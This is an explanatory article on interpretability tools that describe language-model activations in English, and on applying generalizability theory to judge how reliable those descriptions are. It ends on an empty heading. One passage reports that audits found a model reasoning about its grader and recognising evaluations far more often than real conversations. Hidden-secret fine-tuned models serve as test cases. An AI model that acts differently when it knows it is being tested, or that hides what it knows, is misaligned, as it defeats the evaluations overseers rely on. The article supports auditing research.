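# Measuring the reliability of natural language descriptions of neural activations

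## How does one language model describe another's activations?

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Its output may not reveal everything it computed along the way, so since 2024 several research groups have used a second language model to describe the intermediate numbers, called activations. The second model receives some of these activations as input and writes an English description of what they contain. It is hard to know whether to trust a description, because the same activations can produce different ones when the user rewords the question, inserts the activations at another place, draws another random sample, or switches to another describing model. Psychologists have a similar problem with exams and raters, and have statistical methods for dealing with it.

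A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to every vector, using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and a small feed-forward network to transform each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An *activation*, or hidden state, is the vector that the model passes from one layer to the next at a given token. A twenty-token prompt in a model with 36 layers produces 720 activations, and each has a *source position*, the token and layer it comes from. The *target model* produces the activation, and the *interpreter model*, also called a verbalizer, oracle or decoder, describes it.

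Older tools give much less detailed answers. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as positive sentiment, and must first be trained on labelled examples of that property. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation and returns a likely next token. An interpreter model can return whole sentences about properties that nobody specified in advance.

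### Inserting the activation into a prompt

The simplest method needs no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran the target model on a text and copied one activation. They then ran an interpreter model, which could be the same model, on a different prompt and replaced its activation at one token with the copied one. The interpreter computed the remaining layers as usual and wrote a continuation. The interpreter receives only this one vector from the first text, so any information about that text in the continuation must come from the vector or from the interpreter's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede that the later layers may add information the vector never held.

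A user of Patchscopes sets five things: the prompt, the token to overwrite, the layer at which to overwrite it, the interpreter model, and a mapping that adjusts the vector if the two models represent things differently. (Within one model the mapping usually does nothing.)

In one example, the text was "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the model was Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The interpreter's prompt listed three names, each with a short description, and ended in a placeholder, so the model would naturally continue by describing whatever was in the placeholder's position. When the last token's activation from layers 1 to 3 was inserted there, the model described a country. With activations from layers 4 and 5 it described a royal title, and with the one from layer 6 it described Diana herself, with her dates. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret this as the model assembling the name from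 its parts, which seems right. But they inserted each activation at the same layer it came from, so the source layer and the insertion layer changed together, and we can't tell from the example which of the two changed the description.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, arrived at nearly the same procedure by observing that chat models can summarise a passage that comes before the request. They put five placeholder tokens where the passage would go, began the reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", and, at layer 3, replaced all five placeholders with the activation to be described. They hypothesise that a vector from a late layer makes sense at layer 3 because each layer only adds to a running sum, so all layers share roughly one representation. In a test on text-based games, the descriptions were correct about which of two possible states an object was in 60% to 80% of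 the time. The prompt offered both states, so guessing would have been correct about half the time.

SelfIE also partly addresses the worry that the describing model adds its own knowledge. An activation might contain only "Mount Everest" while the description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", because a language model that has written the name tends to continue with what it knows about the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of a description by how much its probability drops when they leave the activation out. Words the model would have written anyway score near zero.

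### Training a model to answer questions

Neither method trains the interpreter to read the vectors it is given. Its original training never included a late-layer vector inserted at an early layer, so it may respond with nonsense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this mismatch as the weakness of Patchscopes-style methods and training the interpreter as the remedy.

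Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) supplied that training in *LatentQA*. They gave the target model prompts that set a persona or a goal, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and saved the activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour. Each training example contains an activation, a question and an answer, and fine-tuning teaches the interpreter to produce the answer from the activation and the question. Pan and colleagues compare this to training language models to answer questions about images.

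The answers in this training come from the prompt's text. An interpreter can therefore get a perfect score by recovering the text near the activation and answering from it, without using any other information in the target model's state. This shortcut, called *text inversion*, makes many seemingly good results hard to interpret.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled the recipe up. An *activation oracle* is an interpreter model fine-tuned to answer free questions about activations. Its prompt names the layer the activations come from, continues with one placeholder token per activation, and ends with a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The training set had about a million examples:

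- 600,000 in which the oracle had to predict the text before or after the activation,
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets,
- 64,000 of Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, which are the standing instructions a chat model receives.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original model, then applied the oracles to fine-tuned copies of that model.

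An oracle does not overwrite its own state at the placeholder. Let $h$ be the target model's activation, $r$ the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ the length of a vector. The oracle continues its computation with

$$\tilde r = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Dividing $h$ by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by $\lVert r\rVert$ then produces a vector as long as the oracle's own state, $r$. The steering coefficient $s$ is normally 1. If $r$ has length 10 and $h$ has length 400, the oracle gets $r$ plus a vector of length 10 in the direction of $h$. An $h$ of length 800 in the same direction would give the same result, so the oracle doesn't receive anything the target model encodes in the length alone.

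Karvonen and colleagues first tried plain replacement, as in LatentQA, but during training the vectors at the placeholder slots grew 20-fold when they inserted activations at layer 0 and 100,000-fold at layer 1. Adding a rescaled copy instead fixed this, and they settled on layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero).

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Oracle training requires answers that are already known. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's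 information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the NLA, which uses English as its dictionary, with the sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool that breaks an activation into entries from a learned dictionary, which people then have to label.

The verbalizer has the target model's architecture and a fixed prompt. The software rescales the activation, inserts it where a special token's embedding (its vector before the first layer) would stand, and samples a description $z$. The reconstructor is a copy of the same architecture that stops at layer $l$, the layer the activation came from. It processes $z$ inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between original and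 reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The average runs over activations from a large body of text and over sampled descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. With invented numbers: if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

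Starting from plain copies of the target model failed because the verbalizer had never received an activation vector as an embedding, so it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both halves on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. That alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, which raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In this stage, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of each activation and receives more reward for those that give a smaller reconstruction error.

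The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Only the warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description that quotes "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a prompt that didn't contain the phrase. A specific false claim like this is called a *confabulation*.

According to Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, NLAs are nevertheless a common tool in the audits developers use to decide whether a model is fit for release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In descriptions from 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, Anthropic found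 signs that Claude was aware of being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Because nobody can look up what the model actually represented in such cases, Anthropic's researchers rely on themes more than on single claims and look for independent confirmation.

### A task with an answer key

To measure how good descriptions are, researchers need a case where the truth is known, such as the *secret-word task*. Karvonen and colleagues took this task from earlier work on eliciting secrets from models, in which researchers fine-tuned copies of a chat model to play a guessing game where each copy gives hints about one word but never says it. The interpreter receives activations from one of these copies and has to name the word. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

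Another advantage of this task is that the word appears in neither the prompt nor the target model's replies, so an interpreter that only recovers nearby text will answer incorrectly.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the largest study of this task, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They used a separate fine-tuned target model for each of 20 secret words, including "moon", "chair" and "blue". Every target model processed the same 100 context prompts, which were short messages such as "Hint me" that make the secret relevant. They recorded the activations at one layer for the last ten tokens of each run. The oracle then answered three questions about these activations, including "What is the secret word in this text?". Each combination of word, context prompt and question is one sample, giving 6,000 samples (20 × 100 × 3) for every pairing of an oracle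 with a method. A method is one of five ways to obtain an answer with a confidence score.

Two of the four oracles came from Karvonen and colleagues and one from the wider research community. Torrielli and colleagues trained the fourth themselves, for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Oracle and target model | Source layer | Layers in the model | Correct, one free-text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 36 | 41% |
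| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 64 | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 42 | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 62 | 43% |

The last column is for answers in which the oracle always took the most probable next token. Without the activations, an oracle would receive identical input for all twenty words and could be right at most one time in twenty, so all four oracles clearly extract some information from the activations. They are wrong more often than right, but they give plenty of both good and bad answers to compare, which is useful for studying reliability. The figure of 6,000 samples slightly overstates the amount of independent evidence, because each target model accounts for 300 samples and there are only twenty different words.

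### Four choices for one activation

Suppose an auditor has one activation from the Qwen3.6-27B model whose word is "blue", taken at layer 48 after the prompt "Hint me". She has to make four decisions before she can get a description of it.

A researcher needs a template, which is the wording that surrounds the activation. The question "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is a secret and that it is a single word, while "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which Karvonen and colleagues used in a different test, presupposes neither. With an NLA, the researcher normally can't choose the template because the prompt is fixed.

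The *insertion position* is the token slot and layer of the interpreter where the vector goes in. The four oracles receive the vector at layer 1, SelfIE at layer 3, and an NLA before the first layer. Training prepares an interpreter for one position, so moving the vector elsewhere risks bringing back the mismatch that training was meant to remove.

The random seed can change the answer when the interpreter samples its words instead of always taking the most probable one. Torrielli and colleagues drew twenty answers per sample and counted how often the most common one came up. On one sample from the "blue" model, the most common answer was correct and came up 75% of the time, while on another it was wrong and came up 10% of the time. A single draw would not have shown this difference, and the oracle's own estimate did not show it either, because the oracle gave a confidence of 100 out of 100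 both times.

Finally, the auditor picks the interpreter model. This can be the trained oracle or, as in Patchscopes, the same chat model without the oracle's fine-tuning. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also passed activations from Vicuna 7B to the larger Vicuna 13B. Another option is an NLA, such as the one Bazzani and Mossing trained for Qwen3-8B and ran on the Qwen3-8B secret-word models.

Torrielli and colleagues vary only some of these factors. They use three questions and twenty draws per sample, but always insert activations at the same layer. The interpreter and target change together because each oracle receives activations from its own base model. A difference between the Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B results could therefore reflect the quality of the oracle, the legibility of the model it describes, or both.

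*Reliability* is the degree to which an answer would recur if the auditor had made other, equally acceptable choices. *Validity* is the degree to which the answer is true of the target model. Reliability can be estimated by repeating the measurement, but estimating validity requires independent access to the truth, which the secret-word task supplies and a real audit usually lacks. Poor reliability limits validity, because if the answers conflict from one seed to the next, most of them must be false. However, good reliability does not guarantee validity. An oracle that answered "ocean" for the "wave" model and "sky" for the "cloud" model, whatever the activation, question or seed, would always tell the two models apart but name the wrong word each time. Reliability also requires more than repetition. Many wrong answers in the study were generic words such as "secret", and an oracle that wrote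 "secret" for all twenty models would be perfectly consistent without distinguishing any of them. For this reason, generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with such measurements, assesses how far scores separate one object from another.

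## What does generalizability theory measure?

Generalizability theory grew out of classical test theory, in which a person's observed score $X$ on a test is a true score $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$X = T + E.$$

A person's true score $T$ is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. If the errors $E$ are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores $X$ (their average squared distance from the mean) equals the variance of $T$ plus the variance of $E$. Reliability is the share of the variance of $X$ that comes from $T$. If the true scores have a variance of 8 and the errors have a variance of 2, reliability is 8/10, or 0.8.

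Nobody can observe the true score $T$, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. The correlation depends on what changed between the two measurements. If one rater grades the same essays again a week later, the error $E$ includes that rater's inconsistencies but no disagreement between raters. If a second rater grades them, $E$ includes that disagreement too. Both correlations are called reliability, but one can be high while the other is low. Similarly, an auditor who resamples an oracle's answer with a new seed and an auditor who rewords the question are measuring different errors, even though each gets a single number for "the error".

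Generalizability theory splits the error $E$ into its sources. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), writes this as $X = T + E_1 + E_2 + \cdots$. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the theory in 1963 and, with Harinder Nanda, expanded it into a book in 1972. The usual introductions are Shavelson and Webb's 1991 primer and Brennan's 2001 textbook.

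The theory also replaces the true score with the *universe score*, the average over all acceptable observations. According to the 1972 book, quoted in *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), the ideal basis for a decision would be "something like the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". The universe score can still differ from the truth, because if every acceptable way of measuring has the same bias, the universe score has it too.

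### Objects, facets and universes

Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly each activation in a set indicates that the target model suspects it is being tested. An interpreter model describes each activation, and a scoring rule turns each description into a number from 0 to 5. The *object of measurement* is whatever the researcher wants the scores to tell apart, which here is the activations. A *facet* is a set of similar measurement conditions, such as templates, insertion positions, seeds or interpreter models. The activations are not a facet here because they are the object of measurement. These roles depend on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to find the best template would make templates the object of measurement and treat differences between activations as unwanted variation.

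The *universe of admissible observations* contains every combination of conditions that the researcher would accept. Brennan (2025) stresses in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (first published in 1992) that the researcher decides which conditions to accept. In his running example, an investigator named Smith measures writing ability and might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters. A colleague interested in grading by high school teachers may have no use for Smith's results, although Smith has done nothing wrong. A report on activation descriptions therefore has to list the templates and interpreters that its author considered acceptable, so that readers can tell whether the results apply to the ones they use.

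A *G study* (for generalizability) collects scores under many conditions and estimates how much variance each source contributes. A *D study* (for decision) uses those estimates, without needing new data, to predict how reliable an average over a planned number of templates, seeds and so on would be. The D study's *universe of generalization*, the set of conditions to which its conclusions should apply, can be narrower than the G study's universe of admissible observations.

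A *crossed* design measures every object under every condition. For example, an interpreter that describes each of 50 activations with each of 6 templates produces 300 descriptions. A *nested* design uses different conditions for different objects, or for different conditions of another facet. If one activation is described only with templates 1 to 3 and another only with templates 4 to 6, a difference between their scores could come from the activations or the templates, and no analysis can separate the two. Seeds are usually nested, because the fifth draw for one activation is unrelated to the fifth draw for another.

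Brennan recommends a fully crossed G study because researchers can use its estimates to predict the results of nested designs as well as crossed ones, which a nested G study doesn't allow. Sometimes the nested design has the higher predicted reliability. In his example, the generalizability coefficient is .74 for three essay prompts with the same two raters, and .76 when each prompt has a different pair of raters. The nested design uses six raters instead of two, so each rater's peculiarities have less effect on the overall score.

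### Splitting a score into effects

With a single facet, let $X_{pi}$ be the score of object $p$ under condition $i$. It is a sum of four terms:

$$X_{pi} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_i + \nu_{pi}.$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all objects and conditions. The object effect $\nu_p$ is how far this object's universe score lies above or below $\mu$, and the condition effect $\nu_i$ is how far this condition raises or lowers scores on average. The last term, $\nu_{pi}$, combines random noise with the *interaction*, which is how much this condition's effect on this object differs from its average effect. One score per combination of object and condition isn't enough to separate the interaction from the noise.

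To see the difference between the two kinds of error, suppose template 1 gives activations A, B and C the scores 4, 3 and 2. If template 2 gives them 3, 2 and 1, every score is one point lower but the gaps between activations are the same, so the templates differ only in their main effect. If template 2 instead gives them 2, 3 and 4, the average score is the same but the order is reversed, so the difference is entirely an interaction between template and activation.

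Each effect has a variance, called a *variance component*. The effects are uncorrelated, so the components add up to the total:

$$\sigma^2(X_{pi}) = \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_{pi}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the universe-score variance, or the signal. How much of the rest counts as error depends on what the researcher will do with the scores. If she only compares activations with each other, and each has met the same templates, the main effect of a template cancels out. The *relative error* $\delta$ then contains only the interaction and noise. If she interprets a score by itself, for instance against a fixed threshold, a template that lowers every score by a point makes every score wrong by a point. The *absolute error* $\Delta$ includes this shift. For an average over $n'_i$ conditions, the two error variances are

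$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pi}}{n'_i}, \qquad \sigma^2(\Delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n'_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pi}}{n'_i}.$$

The division follows because the mean of $n$ uncorrelated errors has $1/n$ the variance of a single error. The prime on $n'_i$ marks the number of conditions planned for the D study, which can differ from the number in the G study.

Both coefficients compare the signal with signal plus error. The *generalizability coefficient* uses relative error and the *dependability coefficient* uses absolute error:

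$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\Delta)}.$$

An interaction between objects and a facet lowers both $E\rho^2$ and $\Phi$, because a condition that affects two objects differently distorts the comparison between them and adds error to each object's score. A facet's main effect lowers only $\Phi$, so $\Phi$ is never higher than $E\rho^2$.

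Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, interprets $E\rho^2$ as approximately the correlation to expect between two repetitions of the whole procedure, each with its own random sample of conditions. In the one-facet crossed design, the usual estimate of $E\rho^2$ is identical to coefficient alpha, which Cronbach introduced in 1951 and psychologists still routinely report for questionnaires.

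Main effects cancel out of comparisons between objects only when the design is crossed, meaning that every object is scored under the same conditions. If the researcher scored A with template 1 and B with template 2, and template 2 lowers every score by a point, the comparison between A and B is off by a point. Shavelson and Webb point out that when every object has its own conditions, relative and absolute error are the same. An auditor who rewords her question for each activation is using such a design, perhaps without noticing.

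Interactions can add as much variance as the differences being measured. Shavelson and Webb report a 1978 study in which Gleser, Green and Winget measured anxiety in 20 survivors of a disaster. Two interviewers each saw every survivor, and two raters scored the interviews. This resembles the description of activations, where an interpreter model produces the text and something else scores it. The variance between survivors was 1.84, the interaction between survivor and interviewer had a variance of 1.82, and the interaction between survivor and rater had a variance of 0.27. A researcher who checked only whether the raters agreed would therefore have missed most of the error. The coefficient was .33 with one interviewer and one rater, and .56 with two of each. By the same formula, adding only a second rater would have raised the coefficient from .33 to .40, compared with .48 for adding only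 a second interviewer.

### A worked example with simulated ratings

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies generalizability theory to language models as raters of student writing. Kishore simulated the scores from chosen variances to demonstrate the method, so the numbers are not evidence about any real model. They are still useful here because the study's facets are nearly the same as those of activation descriptions.

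The objects are 120 short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for a deadline extension. Three language models rate each text from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs for every combination of wording and model. That makes 7,200 ratings. Texts ($p$), prompts ($q$) and models ($m$) are crossed, with runs ($r$) nested inside each combination, and a single rating splits into

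$$X_{pqmr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_{pq} + \nu_{pm} + \nu_{pqm} + \nu_{r:pqm} + \nu_q + \nu_m + \nu_{qm}.$$

The effects that involve the text come first. Among them, $\nu_{r:pqm}$ is the variation from run to run, along with anything else the other terms leave out. Kishore's G study gave these components:

| Source | What it reflects | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts ($p$) | Differences in universe score | 1.089 | 67.5% |
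| Prompts ($q$) | Some prompts are harsher on all texts | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models ($m$) | Some models are harsher on all texts | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Text × prompt | Prompts rank texts differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Text × model | Models rank texts differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Prompt × model | A prompt's harshness varies by model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Text × prompt × model | Three-way interaction | 0.072 | 4.5% |
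| Run and remainder | Variation between repeated runs | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Some of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the variance between models runs from 0.020 to 4.136, because three models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ in general.

Many researchers would start by checking whether repeated runs agree. Kishore measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha ranged from .91 to .94 across the twelve pairs of prompt and model, with a median of .93, so each pair looks highly reliable by the usual standards.

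However, the prompt and the model stay the same across the five runs, so their effects stay the same too. If one model consistently overrates a particular text, it will do so five times, and the agreement will look like information about the text. The table reproduces the figure if all the interactions with prompts and models count as signal:

$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = \frac{1.367}{1.475} \approx .93.$$

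If the researcher would have accepted another prompt or another model, those interactions are errors. For one prompt, one model and one run, the relative error variance is $0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386$, and

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.386} \approx .74.$$

The denominator is still 1.475, and only the classification of 0.278 units of variance has changed. Absolute error also includes the main effects of prompt and model and their interaction, which bring it to 0.525, so $\Phi = 1.089/1.614 \approx .67$.

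Brennan points out that correlating one human rater's scores from two occasions treats that rater's preferences as part of what the researcher set out to measure. The same problem arises for activation descriptions when a researcher asks an oracle one question twenty times and reports how often the answers match.

### Where to spend the next query

For averages over several prompts, models and runs, each component is divided by the number of conditions that it involves:

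$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n'_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n'_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n'_q n'_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{r:pqm}}{n'_q n'_m n'_r},$$

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_q}{n'_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{n'_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{qm}}{n'_q n'_m}.$$

The number of runs, $n'_r$, appears only under the run component. Repeating runs therefore leaves the other errors exactly as they were. Kishore's D study shows what this means for several designs:

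| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per text | $E\rho^2$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | .91 | .87 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Running one configuration five times instead of once raises $E\rho^2$ only from .74 to .78. Even infinitely many runs would raise it only to .80, because the interactions with prompt and model would remain. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models reach .88, with one fewer rating than the five runs. Repeating every combination five times in a 12-rating design brings the total to 60 ratings but raises $E\rho^2$ by only .01.

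Kishore concludes that spreading ratings across both models and prompts improves reliability most. Adding models helps more than adding prompts, because the text-by-model interaction is three times as large as the text-by-prompt interaction. By the same formula, four models with a single prompt would reach a reliability of .89, slightly above the two-by-two design. The advice would change with different variance components, and these numbers should not be assumed to hold for activation oracles.

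Brennan's reanalysis of a science test from the California Assessment Program shows the general pattern in real data. Students did hands-on tasks such as identifying rocks, and three raters scored every task. Raters agreed closely, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. The student-by-task variance component was 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for students themselves, and the student-by-rater component was zero to three decimals. Ten tasks with one rater give a $\Phi$ of .80 from 10 scores per student, while five tasks with three raters give .70 from 15 scores.

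Classical test theory cannot predict this. Its Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test of double length as $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of the original. For five tasks and one rater, $E\rho^2$ is .70, so doubling the number of scores should raise it to .82. Doubling the raters raises it only to .72. The formula halves all of the error variance, but a second rater doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

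### Random and fixed facets

These calculations treat prompts and models as *random* facets, meaning that those in the study represent a larger set. A facet is *fixed* if the conclusions cover only the conditions studied. An audit team can treat the interpreter facet as fixed if it always uses the same three interpreter models and makes no claim about others.

Fixing a facet changes the definition of the universe score. It is now the average over these three models instead of all acceptable models, so the models' shared verdict on a text, including any quirk of this particular trio, is part of what the researcher is measuring. In the formulas, the object-by-model component moves from error to signal. For Kishore's design with four prompts, three models and one run, that component is $0.154/3 \approx 0.051$. With models random,

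$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.079} \approx .93,$$

and with models fixed,

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{1.089 + 0.051}{1.089 + 0.051 + 0.028} \approx .98.$$

$\Phi$ rises from .90 to .96, although the ratings and the total in the denominator stay the same. The higher figure is the right one for the claim that these three models would rank the texts in nearly the same way if asked again with other acceptable prompts, but it is not evidence that a fourth model would agree.

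A large interaction can raise a narrow coefficient. If the text-by-model component in Kishore's table were three times as large, agreement between runs of a single configuration would rise from .93 to .94, while $E\rho^2$ over prompts and models would fall from .74 to .61. Brennan, following Michael Kane, uses this mechanism to explain the old puzzle of why standardising a testing procedure makes it more reliable but less valid. Standardising on one template could likewise make activation descriptions more reliable but less valid.

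If every facet is fixed, every repetition uses identical conditions, so there is nothing to generalize over and all error variances are zero by definition. Brennan calls this result nonsensical. It can easily happen with language models. If an auditor uses one template, one insertion position and one interpreter, and always takes the most probable next token, repeated descriptions of the same activation should be identical, whichever activation she chooses.

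Whether a facet should count as random is a matter of judgment. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that experts choose test items rather than drawing them at random from all possible items. Researchers don't draw templates at random from all English questions either. Shavelson and Webb answer with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. A facet can count as random if the researcher would be willing to swap the conditions in the study for others outside it.

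This test seems workable for templates. Kishore suggests settling the scoring instructions first, varying only features that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the instructions or the output format, and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. A wording that adds a criterion is a different instrument and doesn't belong in the facet. Interpreter models are a harder case. The four oracles in Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word study each work with a different target model, so one can't replace another and still describe the same activation. Where only two or three interpreters exist for a target model, it is more honest to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to them than to claim that they represent a population.

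### The same instrument on similar activations

The signal in both coefficients is the variance between objects, so the choice of objects affects the result as much as the quality of the instrument does. Suppose Kishore's raters made errors of the same size on a more uniform set of texts, whose universe scores were spread half as widely. Halving the spread divides the variance by four, from 1.089 to 0.272. For a single rating,

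$$E\rho^2 = \frac{0.272}{0.272 + 0.386} \approx .41, \qquad \Phi = \frac{0.272}{0.272 + 0.525} \approx .34,$$

compared with .74 and .67 before. The design with four prompts and three models would drop from .93 to .77. Nothing about the raters has changed.

The researcher who scores how strongly each activation suggests that the target model suspects a test can get a high coefficient if half of the activations come from coding benchmarks and half from ordinary conversations, because the universe scores may differ widely. If all of them come from ordinary conversations, almost every universe score may be close to zero, and the same interpreter with the same templates can get a low coefficient. In practice, the drop could be smaller than the formula predicts, because scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary and the errors might shrink too. A developer can also raise a coefficient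 by adding a few activations that any method would tell apart. If an oracle gives every activation the same universe score, any error brings both coefficients to zero.

The size of the error doesn't depend on how varied the texts are. The square root of an error variance is a *standard error of measurement*, expressed in the units of the scale. For a single rating by Kishore, it is 0.62 points for comparisons between texts and 0.72 points for a score taken by itself. On a scale from 0 to 5, a standard error of 0.72 is small enough to separate a 1 from a 4 but too large to separate a 2 from a 2.5.

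Brennan argues that coefficients almost always need this kind of information beside them. Brennan also recommends the signal-to-noise ratio, $\sigma^2_p/\sigma^2(\delta)$, because, unlike the coefficients, it responds in proportion to changes in error. With a single facet, raising $E\rho^2$ from .50 to .55 takes 22% more conditions, while raising it from .90 to .95 takes 111% more.

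## How can a written description be turned into a score?

Generalizability theory analyzes numerical scores, but an interpreter model produces text. Researchers must therefore choose a rule for converting descriptions into scores before they can run a G study. The variance components are estimated from those scores, so two rules can give different reliability coefficients for the same descriptions.

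An example from Bazzani and Mossing shows how much the scoring rule matters. The source text announces a Korean language programme event, mentions a prize of Cornell gift cards, and breaks off at "would like to raise awareness of". Their baseline NLA correctly describes a Korean language event and the closing phrase, but it also places the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago and adds a series of Korean lunches that isn't in the text. A second NLA, trained with a penalty for false claims, describes the text as an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", likely at a university.

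| Scoring rule | Baseline NLA | Penalised NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer: does it name Cornell? | 0 | 0 |
| Stated claim: does it mention Korean? | 1 | 1 |
| Judge's rating: share of claims that are true | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Probability of "Cornell" on a list of four universities | .02 | .25 |

The claim counts come from a quick reading by hand, and the probabilities are made up for illustration. The third rule makes the second description look perfect. The fourth makes the first description worse than useless, because a reader who relied on it would pick the wrong university, while a reader of the second would only have to guess. The count of 3 out of 6 also depends on the scorer, because someone who treats the two wrong universities as one false claim gets 3 out of 5. A fifth option, the distance between text embeddings, can only compare pairs of descriptions, not score a single one.

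### Exact answers

Matching a description against a known answer is simple, but it requires rules for what counts as a match. In the secret-word study, Torrielli and colleagues took the first of the twenty candidate words to appear in the output as the answer, and counted an output with none of them as wrong. An NLA produces whole paragraphs, so Bazzani and Mossing gave each one to Claude Opus 4.8, which guessed three words. They counted it as correct if any guess matched the secret word, ignoring endings such as "-s" and "-ing". A success rate based on three guesses isn't comparable with one based on a single answer.

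Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, scored the same answers by several rules. They trained some oracles on activations from a model that hides a word, then asked those oracles for the word. In one setting, 35% of the answers contained the exact word, and 51% counted as correct when Claude Sonnet also accepted close associates. For an ordinary oracle, the two figures were 94% and 99%. The choice of rule therefore changed the measured difference between the oracles from 59 percentage points to 48. They also recorded the hidden word's probability and rank among the oracle's possible outputs, which can reveal a near miss.

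Scoring answers as right or wrong creates a problem for a G study because the scores then reflect how easy each activation is to read, not what it contains. If an oracle named every secret word correctly, every activation would score 1, so the variance between activations would be zero and the coefficient undefined. Torrielli and colleagues found that accuracy varies by an order of magnitude from one secret word to another, so a high coefficient for correctness might show only that some words are consistently easy. Scoring the content of descriptions is a better way to test whether they tell activations apart. For example, a score could record whether each description names "moon" across activations from all twenty target models, in which case a perfect oracle would have a coefficient of 1.

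### Judge models

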